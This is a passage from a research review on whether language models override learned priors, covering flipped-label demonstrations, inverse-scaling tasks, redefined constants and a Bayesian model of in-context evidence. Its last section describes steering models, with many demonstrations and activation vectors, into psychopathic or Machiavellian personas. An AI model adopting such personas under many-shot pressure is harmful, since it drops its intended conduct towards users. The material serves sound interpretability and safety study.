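A year before the flipped-label experiment, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) came close to concluding, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, that models don't learn from examples that contradict their training. They gave six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, 16 demonstrations with either correct or random labels. Across 26 datasets, models usually scored 0 to 5 percentage points lower with random labels than with correct ones. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, a 6B model, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, although its performance on classification fell by nearly 10%.

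Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how to lay out the answer, and that the model relies on its prior to match inputs to labels. Replacing the labels with random English words hurt performance more than shuffling the real ones, which fits that account. The difference was typically 5 to 16 percentage points when models predicted the label directly.

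This conflicts with the flipped-label results less than it seems to. In a task with two labels, about half of a set of random labels are correct, and the set contains no consistent rule that contradicts the model's prior, so it is sensible for the model to fall back on that prior. Also, the largest model in the study was GPT-3, whose accuracy never fell below chance when Wei and colleagues tested it with flipped labels.

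*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) raised a more serious objection. Min and colleagues had looked only at final answers, and a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. Kossen and colleagues instead measured the probabilities, in Llama and Falcon models with 7B to 70B parameters, using as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. When a model could do the task, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. The largest Llama 2 model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

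The researchers also asked models to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task no model could have seen in training. All but one of the models did better than chance. Together, these results make it hard to argue that models ignore the labels in demonstrations.

### How far do predictions flip?

Kossen and colleagues then flipped the labels. Models learned to give the flipped label more often than chance, and the paper rejects the claim that small models don't change their predictions. But the models remained much less certain of flipped labels than of correct ones, and the gap levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, then stopped making a difference. They concluded that the prior has a lasting effect which demonstrations can't fully overcome.

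Kossen and colleagues present this as contradicting Wei and colleagues, but much of the disagreement is about what counts as overriding a prior. Wei and colleagues count a prior as overridden when accuracy, measured against the correct labels, falls below 50%. Kossen and colleagues require that a model given enough flipped examples become as confident in the flipped labels as it would be in correct ones. A model can easily meet the first standard and fail the second, by printing "negative" for a glowing review while still giving "positive" a substantial probability. The first standard matters more to a user who sees only the printed answer, while the second is relevant to how easily later text in the prompt could change the answer back. When Kossen and colleagues switched from correct to flipped labels partway through a prompt, or the other way round, the models favoured whichever labelling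 was closer to the question.

Larger models didn't consistently lose less confidence when the labels were flipped. Kossen and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible labels. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised entropy by 0.52 in the 7B Llama 2 model and by only 0.17 in the 70B one. On news topics, it raised entropy by 0.75 in the 7B model and 1.00 in the 70B one. A later paper, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), also found that demonstrations alone did very badly on a reasoning task with "Yes" and "No" swapped, while methods that changed the model's weights did significantly better.

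### Is the ability "emergent"?

Wei and colleagues called override an emergent ability, one missing in smaller models and present in larger ones. Part of that impression comes from measuring accuracy. In the earlier film review example, "positive" leads "negative" by 2.2 in log-probability. If flipped demonstrations shift the balance toward "negative" by 1.8 in a small model and by 2.6 in a large one, the small model still gives "positive" about 60% probability and prints it, while the large one gives it about 40% and prints "negative". The shift is less than 50% larger in the large model, but accuracy shows no change in the small model and a complete reversal in the large one.

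Evidence from small models suggests that the ability to learn from contradictory examples emerges more gradually with size. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on classification tasks, consistently replacing each correct label with a wrong one. All seven gave the replacement labels more often with demonstrations than without. Very small models therefore learn something from contradictory examples, but this doesn't show that they override their priors, because a model that starts far below chance on the replacement labels can improve a lot and still usually give the original answer.

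Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the computation inside the models, mainly with arbitrary labels, by swapping internal activations between nearly identical prompts. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) record at each label what kind of sentence came before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers copy labels whose recorded category matches that sentence towards the output. Another group of heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, makes the model less likely to output the most recent label.

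With real words as labels, the same kinds of heads carry the part of the answer that follows the demonstrations, while the part that follows the words' meaning comes from elsewhere in the model, so g and h are close to physically separate. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, the brakes suppressed word meaning more strongly in models that leaned further towards the flipped labels. The components are therefore present in models much smaller than those in which Wei and colleagues first saw override, but they vary in how strongly they act.

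Models also don't all cross 50% at the same size. The base Llama-3.1-8B that scored 37.4% has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the GPT-3 model that only fell to chance, and it was given eight demonstrations, while GPT-3 was given 32. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for film reviews alone and the other is an average over six tasks. But parameter count doesn't set the threshold, and better or longer training may now have some of the effect that size had in 2023.

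Krishna Kumar concludes the opposite from the same data, claiming that models of 1B to 12B cannot override label meanings and have an override rate of exactly zero. The paper defines that rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, but no answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. Ordinary accuracy is more useful, and in this range it does not rise or fall steadily with model size. After eight film reviews with flipped labels, the Gemma 3 models scored 66.9% (1B), 81.6% (4B) and 63.0% (12B). The 1B model could barely do the task without demonstrations, so its low score is weak evidence about override.

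### Why larger models might be more sensitive

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) first repeated the experiment with Llama models of 3B to 70B on five two-label datasets. As more labels were flipped, accuracy fell further in the larger models, while in the small ones it stayed fairly flat and was seldom worse than guessing. The trend in base models was similar to that in chat models, or stronger.

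They then offered a mathematical explanation, based on a very simple network that learns to predict a number from examples in its prompt. The size of the network determines how many features of the input it can use. A small network keeps the most important ones, and a larger one adds features that matter less. If the task depends only on the features the small network already covers, the extra error from using a larger one is approximately

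extra error ≈ (r′ − r) × (S + σ²) ÷ M

where r and r′ are the numbers of features the smaller and larger networks use, S is the strength of the real signal, σ² is the amount of noise in the labels and M is the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, going from 4 features to 12 adds half of S + σ² to the error. More demonstrations shrink the penalty. If the task depends on features that the small network lacks, the larger one can come out ahead.

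A second model, in which size means the number of attention heads, gave a similar result. Shi and colleagues also inserted irrelevant sentences into film-review prompts. Llama-2-13B attended mainly to the review, whereas Llama-2-70B attended to both the review and the inserted sentences.

This theory explains sensitivity to noise better than it explains override. The networks in the regression model train on tasks whose weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so a fully reversed task is as familiar as the original and there is no prior to overcome. A consistent flip is also a clean rule rather than noise. The theory gives a reason why a few bad labels might move a large model towards chance, but much less reason why the model would fall further to 22.5%, which requires using the reversed rule. An alternative Bayesian account, in which a model weighs demonstrations as evidence against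 its prior, naturally allows for both a prior and a consistent reversal.

### When the demonstrated rule is false

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which following the demonstrations counts as failure, whereas the flipped-label test counts it as success. Each of its 3,500 items presents a pseudo-scientific rule from a field such as physics or statistics, gives several worked examples that apply it, and asks a new question. The prompt hints that the rule is, for instance, somebody's personal theory, and the right answer is the one that holds in reality. The main score is the share of answers that match reality, out of those that match either reality or the false rule.

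Among Qwen3 base models, that share fell slightly with size, from 27.58% at 0.6B parameters to 24.12% at 14B. Over the same range, accuracy on a general test of in-context learning rose from 44.85% to 72.25%. The larger models were much better at learning from demonstrations but no better at rejecting bad ones.

The first figure changed little, and even the 0.6B model mostly followed the false rule, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models stick to their priors. Perhaps a small model's prior on a technical question is weak enough for a few examples to override, while its prior on the meaning of "positive" is among its strongest. The demonstrations misled the models more than the statement of the rule did. Removing the demonstrations raised the share of realistic answers by an average of 29.83 percentage points, compared with 7.53 for removing the statement.

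Current post-trained models are also susceptible to a coherent false theory. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the realistic answer 55.08% of the time on this measure and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.56%, with four other recent models between 37% and 45%. Flan-PaLM's reluctance to follow flipped labels therefore doesn't generalise to post-trained models in this setting. Li and colleagues also found that training methods meant to strengthen learning from demonstrations, among which they include symbol tuning, could reduce the share of realistic answers by up to 14.95 percentage points. This readiness to follow examples is more dangerous when the examples show harmful behaviour.

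### True examples of unusual things

Demonstrations can also help by countering a model's prior when it is wrong about the case at hand. Vision-language models often say that a three-legged peacock in a picture has two legs, because peacocks normally do. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether demonstrations with truthful labels correct such errors in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026). A demonstration might show a five-legged dog with the answer "5".

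The study covered counting legs, naming colours and shapes, and judging direction and position. In some pictures the usual answer was correct, and in others the researchers had made it wrong. If demonstrations only taught the answer format, accuracy should improve equally on both kinds of picture. The table shows how accuracy changed from no demonstrations to 16 for the two larger Qwen3-VL models.

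| Model | Pictures that contradict the prior | Pictures that fit the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| 235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

Gains in the 4B and 8B models were smaller and less concentrated on the contradictory pictures. In judging which way an object faces, 16 demonstrations improved the 235B model by 39.8 percentage points on contradictory pictures but made the 8B model 11.5 points worse. Shuffling the labels made little difference to the small models, which suggests that they barely used the demonstrations' labels.

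This is good evidence that larger models use demonstrations more selectively against a prior, but unlike in the flipped-label test, the correct answer is visible in the picture. The demonstrations only have to direct the model to evidence it already has, whereas in a flipped-label test they are the only reason to give the unusual answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that after 16 demonstrations, models attended less to the parts of the image that identified the animal and more to the legs. Blocking the identifying parts, with no demonstrations, improved the 32B model's leg counting by 14.2 percentage points.

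Demonstrations stopped helping when the models lacked the underlying skill. When the researchers removed the animals and asked the models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes in an image, demonstrations didn't reliably improve accuracy, and they reduced it for some numbers. The models had no prior to override in that task, and they weren't good at counting that high.

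## Do larger models obey explicit instructions that contradict their training?

The first large collection of evidence suggested that larger models follow explicit instructions against their priors less readily than they follow flipped labels. One might expect the reverse, since a model given an explicit instruction doesn't have to infer the rule from demonstrations.

### Misspellings, famous quotations and a new value for pi

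The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest that offered money for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the contest's 99 entries and 11 winners, and attributes several of the winning results to strong priors.

In one of these tasks, Resisting Correction, the prompt tells the model to repeat its input and shows two sentences copied correctly. It then gives a sentence with a typo: "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The model should copy "prios" without correcting it to "priors". In Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and starts it with "Absence makes the heart grow". The model should write "heavy" instead of the famous ending, "fonder". In Redefine, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first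 digit, so the answer is 4, not 3. People find these tasks easy, and in samples of at least 50 items per task, crowd workers agreed with the intended answers every time.

A model's answer is whichever of the two options it gives the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had about twice as many parameters as any model in the contest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

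| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

Other model families had similar trouble. McKenzie and colleagues ranked models by training compute, which grows with both parameters and data. On Memo Trap, most families got steadily worse as compute increased, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest.

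### Recovery at the largest sizes

On two of the three tasks, Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, PaLM's accuracy fell and then partly recovered as the model grew, but the 540B model remained less accurate than the 1B model. Wei, Kim and colleagues call this fall and recovery U-shaped scaling. They found it on six of the 11 prize-winning tasks, though the recovery was often incomplete. On four others, including Redefine, accuracy still fell with size.

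Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task", though they call this explanation speculative and did not test it. In Memo Trap, the distractor is reciting the quotation. A small model can neither recite it nor follow the instruction, a medium-sized one can recite it, and a large enough one can ignore the quotation and follow the instruction. The squared Stroop tasks produced a similar dip.

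If this is right, the small models' scores are a poor baseline for judging obedience. A model that has barely learned to expect "priors" can copy "prios" without overriding anything, and a model that has never learned the saying about absence has no famous ending to override. In the terms used earlier, h is small for these models. As models grow, h rises, and on these tasks it rises faster than g for a while. That makes part of the decline less alarming than it looks. But a score of 31% on Memo Trap is a real failure to override, because the model chose the famous ending much more often than it would have by guessing.

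The larger models could often do better when the prompt included a worked example. One example raised the 540B model's score from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine and from 40.2% to 57.8% on Memo Trap. The model scored 82.5% on Memo Trap when the example also included step-by-step reasoning and the model wrote out its own before answering. The 1B model scored only 4.5% in that format, probably because it couldn't produce usable reasoning. A bare instruction therefore understated what the large model could do, though a user who has to add a worked example to get the model to change a quotation might reasonably call it hard to steer.

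### Instruction tuning did not always help

Most of the contest's models were base models, but post-training did not prevent the failure on Resisting Correction. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on this task declined more steeply with scale in two post-trained series. OpenAI had trained one on model outputs that people rated highly, and Anthropic had trained the other with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Instruction tuning similarly strengthened Flan-PaLM's prior about labels.

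People probably rate text without typing errors higher, so training on their ratings may reward a model for correcting "prios" as well as for following instructions. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Anthropic's models, because their input was supposed to be formatted as a dialogue and wasn't.

Post-training may have helped on another task, where the model had to end an alternating sequence of symbols unexpectedly. For example, after "A, B, A, B, A", the right answer is another A. Among the larger models, only GPT-4, its post-trained version and OpenAI's post-trained GPT-3 models ever answered correctly.

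### More trouble with redefinition

Researchers found the same decline with other redefinitions. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a test in which a line of Python code swaps the functions `len` and `print`. Larger models were more likely to keep using the functions in the usual way, even though the swap made this wrong.

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) redefined 15 mathematical and physical constants, along with common units. Some prompts gave a constant a new number, and others gave it the value of a different constant. Larger models returned to the memorised values more often. They also declined to answer less often, and gave wrong answers instead. Prompt wording affected how often this happened but didn't prevent it.

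For some of the questions, it is unclear what counts as obedience. One asks for π multiplied by 3, which clearly calls for the new value of π, but another asks for the Earth's surface area. Redefining π doesn't change the size of the planet, so a model that reports the real area might have understood the question correctly.

The form of the instruction matters too. *Code over Words* (2026) describes a test with counterintuitive rules for a game. When the rules were in ordinary language, Llama-3-70B scored −0.18 and kept to the words' usual meanings more than the 8B version did. When the researchers wrote the same rules as variable assignments in code, the 70B model scored +0.29, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The researchers argue that code strips words of their associations, but that can't be true of code in general, since the names `len` and `print` have strong associations.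 A more modest reading is that larger models can apply an unusual rule well when its wording doesn't call up the usual one.

### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled sums

The best evidence that larger models obey instructions that contradict their training comes from Farajidizaji and Raina, who tested five post-trained Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8B to 27B parameters, on nine datasets. The models had to reverse sentiments, choose an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, and give double the correct answer to arithmetic problems. Farajidizaji and Raina worded each instruction three ways.

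Their failure rate, as explained earlier, covers only items that the model can already solve. Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions and gets eight right. Told to pick an incorrect option, it still picks the right one on six of those eight. It also picks the right option on one of the two questions it had got wrong before. The failure rate is

6 ÷ 8 = 75%

Counting all ten questions would give 7 out of 10, or 70%, but in the seventh case the model apparently didn't know which option to avoid.

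The table shows the percentage failure rates for four of the datasets. RACE-Middle tests reading comprehension at middle-school level, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA test elementary science, and MultiArith consists of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | RACE-Middle | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.72 | 79.75 | 70.63 | 60.69 |
| 2B | 97.97 | 92.06 | 83.64 | 21.51 |
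| 4B | 80.74 | 36.06 | 30.80 | 19.91 |
| 9B | 25.09 | 20.06 | 15.73 | 5.19 |
| 27B | 4.15 | 0.53 | 1.38 | 17.73 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the smallest models nearly always ignored the instruction that contradicted their training, and the largest nearly always followed it. Larger models were also more accurate under the ordinary instruction, with accuracy on RACE-Middle rising from 70.15% to 95.01%. But greater knowledge alone can't explain the fall in the failure rate, because that rate excludes questions a model couldn't answer.

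A model that ignored the question and chose randomly among four options would have a failure rate of 25%, which is about what the 9B model scored on RACE-Middle. Only the 27B model's rate on that dataset is low enough to show that it was reliably avoiding the right option. From 0.8B to 2B, the models got better at all three sets of questions but worse at following the instruction to get them wrong. This hints at the earlier U-shape, but the differences between wordings are large enough that it may be noise.

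MultiArith is the exception. The 27B model could solve 97.04% of the problems but returned the ordinary answer to 17.73% of those it could solve, more than three times the rate of the 9B model. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts any number other than the original answer as a departure from the habit, even if it isn't the doubled answer. This could make the 9B model look more obedient than it is if it makes more arithmetic mistakes. The rates for the smallest models are even less informative. The 2B model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems, so its apparent obedience is based on very few cases.

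Wording had the greatest effect on mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9B model's average failure rate was 57.29%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings, so it must have obeyed one wording almost every time and mostly ignored another. This may be worse for a user than a model that consistently ignores such instructions, because success with one wording doesn't predict success with another.

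The experiment covers one family of models, with extended reasoning switched off. On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina took the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's response, so the response couldn't be a clarifying question or an objection. These choices make models of different sizes easy to compare but leave out much of what happens in ordinary use.

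### The old meaning under a right answer

A model can give the requested answer while its old associations still affect the probabilities. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this with a test modelled on the Stroop task. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must use only that glossary to supply a word related to "doctor". It should favour "forest" over "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class", and keeps everything else the same. Wang calculates

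lead = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

interference = lead in the control prompt − lead in the doctor prompt

For the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the lead was 16.78 in the control prompt and 8.03 in the doctor prompt, so the interference was 8.75. The drop is large, but a lead of 8.03 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". An accuracy test that compared only these two answers would count both prompts as successes and would not detect the interference.

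Wang tested 11 model settings, using base and instruction-tuned models from four families with 1B to 9B parameters. On average, the old meaning interfered in every setting, with scores from 1.31 to 2.71. Arbitrary new meanings like "forest" caused the most interference, with an average of 3.97, and opposites, such as defining "small" as "big", caused the least, with 1.16. In a regression that controlled for wording, model family and other differences, interference was lower in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. The size trend agrees with the Qwen3.5 results.

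The stronger a model's usual preference for "hospital", the more interference there was, except when the new meaning was an opposite. The relation was surprisingly weak, with each extra unit of prior preference associated with about 0.11 extra units of interference. If the glossary only added support for "forest" and left the habit's lead, h, unchanged, that figure should be close to 1. The lower figure suggests that a definition also weakens the old association in context, although an imprecise measure of the prior preference would also make the relation look weaker.

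To find where the interference arises, Wang used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. The experiment used five models of 1B to 2B parameters and prompts that redefined words as their opposites. Wang copied activations from the control prompt at three places: the word being defined, the new meaning in the definition, and the word in the later question. Together, these restored an average of 92% to 106% of the lost lead, depending on the model.

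The prompts differ at two of the three places, so copying activations there comes close to replacing the troublesome word, and some recovery is unsurprising. The third place, the new meaning, is more interesting because the word there is the same in both prompts. When Wang took only that activation from an unrelated item, recovery fell in all 142 cases. The old answer still lost support, but the new one usually lost much more. Suppressing the old answer is therefore not enough if the model also loses the new meaning given in the instruction. The unrelated items generally had different new meanings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the link between a word and its definition from the effect of the new word itself.

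### Harder questions bring the prior back

Looking up one altered fact is much easier than using it in a longer calculation. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested this with a database of football players, clubs and transfers. They made a second version with the same structure but false details, such as different capitals, stadiums and dates of birth. The prompt told the models to use only the tables, and the correct answer was always the one based on the version they were given.

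The 214 pairs of questions had three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions required looking up a value in a single table. The next level required connecting tables, for instance to find the country of a player's club. The hardest also required steps such as sorting transfers by date or comparing several records. The table shows the percentage of right answers with the real data, then with the altered data, both rounded to whole numbers.

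| Model | Single table | Several tables | Several steps over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 / 100 | 95 / 85 | 77 / 58 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98 / 100 | 95 / 89 | 95 / 89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 / 97 | 90 / 70 | 66 / 55 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80 / 66 | 63 / 34 | 43 / 35 |

GPT-5.4-Mini followed the false tables perfectly on simple questions but lost 10 percentage points on the second level and 19 on the third (14 of 74 questions). The larger Qwen3.5 model lost less than the smaller one on the first two levels. It lost slightly more on the hardest level, but it also had more correct answers to lose.

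Wang and Liu read the explanations that accompanied the changed answers and found that models often justified them with real-world knowledge. That supports their view that the prior returns as reasoning gets harder. But the gap could also arise because a model that can't work through the tables may still remember the right answer when the data is real. Memory can then raise its score on the original database as well as lower its score on the altered one. If so, the model falls back on the prior after failing to work out the answer, and better table reasoning would close much of the gap. Wang and Liu plan to ask the same questions without any tables, which would show what each model already knew and help separate the two explanations.

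*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) kept the reasoning simple but changed the rules. Models read a commentary on a penalty shootout and named the winner. In one version, a team scored by missing the net. Gemma-2 27B was right 81% of the time under normal rules and 48% under this one, while Llama-3.1-405B was right 100% and 99% of the time. The two models differ in training as well as size, and the 27B model had trouble with the counting even under normal rules.

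Unlike in the PaLM experiments, worked examples lowered scores, and the 27B model got only 7% on the reversed rule when given them. Scores also fell under normal rules, where the examples don't contradict any habit, so much of the drop is probably unrelated to priors. The models were less certain when they answered wrongly, but as Albright and colleagues point out, that doesn't establish a bias towards real football.

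### Why the trends disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the models had been trained to follow requests. A base model treats a request for a new ending to a quotation as text to continue, and the famous ending may be a good prediction of what comes next. Wang and Liu's results show how much post-training can matter. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 5.14% of questions about the real tables, while the instruction-tuned version correctly answered 68.22%. On the altered tables, the tuned version's accuracy was only 43.46%.

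Post-training doesn't always make models defer more to the prompt, though. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) examines how often models go along with beliefs in a prompt that contradict what they have memorised. In the Llama3 and Gemma3 families, larger models did so less often. Most base models went along with the beliefs at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions, though Qwen3-8B was a notable exception. This fits the earlier results on false statements about capitals. A developer can reasonably want a model to resist a false belief but give a wrong answer when asked for one, so training can make models less likely to accept false beliefs and more likely to follow such requests. Tasks such as Redefine fall between these cases, because "π is 462" looks like a false statement unless the model recognises it as a stipulation.

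Differences in scoring explain some of the rest. The contest's measure gives a small model credit for choosing the unusual answer even if it never learned the usual one. Farajidizaji and Raina's measure leaves out questions the model can't answer, so their trend is a better test of override. But their measure would count the "forest" example as a complete success, because it ignores how strongly the old answer competes. That competition usually doesn't matter to a user who needs one short answer.

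The habit's remaining pull may matter more when a task has several steps. In the simple inequality, a model follows an instruction as long as g exceeds h, so the habit can keep some pull without changing the answer. If g weakens as the model carries an altered fact through several tables, that same pull could change the answer. This would connect Wang's results with those of Wang and Liu, but nobody has yet tested the link by measuring interference at each step of a longer problem.

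### Models that reason before answering

The two dedicated reasoning models in the shootout experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's 253B version of Llama 3.1, scored 100% under every set of rules without worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Albright and colleagues didn't class as a reasoning model, did equally well. The games were too short to show differences among the best models.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models had done worse in 2022. They varied how long the models reasoned and found little sign that longer reasoning made performance on these tasks worse.

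More reasoning can still lead a model away from a sensible prior. In one task, models had to predict students' grades from several facts about them, only some of which were useful. With longer reasoning, some models shifted from reasonable expectations to plausible but misleading features. Worked examples largely corrected this. This is the reverse of Memo Trap, because the prior was right and the extra reasoning was harmful.

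Gema and colleagues varied how long each model reasoned, so their results can't show whether larger frontier models obey unusual instructions more reliably. Newer results, such as those for GPT-5.4-Mini, come from smaller commercial models, and companies seldom disclose the sizes of their closed models. The clearest evidence of a size trend still comes from open models with 27B parameters or fewer. Simple instructions to reverse an answer are probably too easy to be a useful test of the strongest current systems. Long tasks built on altered facts would be a better one.

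## How does a model weigh the prompt against what it learned?

A prompt overrides a habit when its support for the unusual answer, g, exceeds the habit's lead, h. We can't tell from this inequality how g grows as a prompt gets longer, or whether a model that follows flipped labels sooner has weaker habits or gets more out of each example. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, offers a way to separate these two explanations.

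### From prior odds to an answer

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with flipped labels. Either the labels are reversed or they have their usual meaning, and the odds of a reversal are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. According to Bayes' rule,

odds after the prompt = odds before the prompt × (probability of the prompt if labels are reversed ÷ probability of the prompt if they are not)

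Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + evidence

"Prior" here means before the prompt and "posterior" means after it. The evidence is the logarithm of the ratio in brackets. A function called the sigmoid then converts the log posterior odds, L, into a probability:

P(reversed) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

Finally, we assume that this is also the probability of the reversed answer. In the earlier example, "positive" led by 2.2, so the log prior odds of the reversed answer are −2.2, and the printed answer changes once the evidence from the prompt exceeds 2.2. This is the inequality g > h again, where g is the evidence and h is the log prior odds with the sign changed.

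Because the sigmoid is S-shaped, the same amount of evidence can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on where the log-odds start. Raising the log-odds from −8 to −6 moves the probability from 0.03% to 0.2%, which hardly anyone would notice. Raising them from −1 to 1 moves it from 27% to 73%.

An instruction is also evidence, since a request for the opposite sentiment is much more likely to come before a reversed answer than before an ordinary one. But the strength of this evidence is hard to calculate, so most of this research counts demonstrations instead. *Stories in Space* (2026), which examines how models respond to ordinary prose, notes that the amount of evidence varies enormously with the text. It avoids this problem by tracking how a model moves through a small space of concepts, which researchers can read from the model's internal activations.

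### Why later examples count for less

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) starts by assuming that each label that contradicts a hypothesis lowers the hypothesis's log-probability by a fixed amount. If all N labels in a prompt fit the reversed rule, the evidence for that rule should then grow in proportion to N.

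Real models gain less and less from each further example. The surprise of an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In many experiments, surprise falls roughly as a power of the example's position n in the prompt:

surprise of example n ≈ a constant + A ÷ n^α

The constant is the surprise that would remain however long the prompt became, and α lies between 0 and 1. An example that the model already predicts well gives it little reason to change, so Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence accordingly. Adding up the part that shrinks, over N examples, gives approximately

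A × (1 + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ γ × N^(1−α), where γ = A ÷ (1 − α)

If α is 0.3, the evidence grows as N^0.7, so doubling the number of examples multiplies the evidence by about 1.6. The first example adds γ, and the hundredth adds about 0.18γ.

This discount is an added assumption that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues took it from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which used it to describe how networks learn during training. A plausible justification is that examples overlap, so the fiftieth reversed review mostly repeats what the first forty-nine showed. α would be zero for a learner that made full use of independent examples.

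### A worked case

In this example with invented numbers, a small model has prior log odds of −6 for the reversed answer, and N examples add 0.5 × N^0.7 to them. A larger model has a stronger prior against the reversed answer, with log odds of −8, but the same examples add twice as much, N^0.7. The table shows each model's probability of giving the reversed answer.

| Examples | Small model | Larger model |
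|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7% | 26% |
| 32 | 42% | 96% |
| 64 | 96% | over 99% |

A model's answer flips when the evidence is as strong as the prior. This happens at (6 ÷ 0.5)^(1/0.7), or about 35 examples, for the small model and at 8^(1/0.7), or about 20, for the larger one. A larger model can therefore have the stronger prior and still flip after fewer examples. With seven examples or fewer, though, the larger model is less likely than the small one to give the reversed answer, so a test with four examples would rank the two models in the opposite order from a test with 32.

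The flipping point depends only on the ratio between the prior and γ. Doubling the small model's prior to −12 would move the flipping point from 35 examples to about 94, and so would halving γ. An experiment that records only the flipping point therefore can't distinguish a weak prior from strong evidence, so it also has to measure how the model answers with no examples.

### Fitting the formula to real models

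Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five personas that the model doesn't normally adopt: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona had a set of 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, and the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the persona's answer to a new question. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the questions, so a model couldn't succeed just by agreeing.

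They combined these examples with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal activations. They made each vector by subtracting the model's average activations for one kind of answer from its average activations for the opposite kind. The full formula is

log posterior odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering and a is the effect of each unit of it. Steering adds the same amount whatever the number of examples, which is just what a change of prior would do. In the invented case, steering worth +2 would make the small model flip at about 20 examples instead of 35, and steering worth −2 would delay the flip to more than 50.

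The formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The persona's answers became more likely slowly at first, then rapidly around the 50% mark, and then levelled off. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The formula also worked on a flipped-label task, with a correlation of 0.96. In this task, the model had to label financial news using "positive", "neutral" and "negative" with their meanings rotated. The model needed substantially more examples than for the personas, either because its prior on those words is stronger or because a rotation of three labels is harder to work out.

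A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers held out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted them from the rest. The formula mostly had to fill gaps between curves it had already fitted. This doesn't show that it could predict a model's behaviour after 128 examples from its response to eight. The researchers also fitted averages over 100 randomly chosen prompts, and a single prompt could flip much earlier or later than the average. Very strong steering pushed the answers back towards 50%, and steering had no clear effect on a small model called Phi-4-mini.

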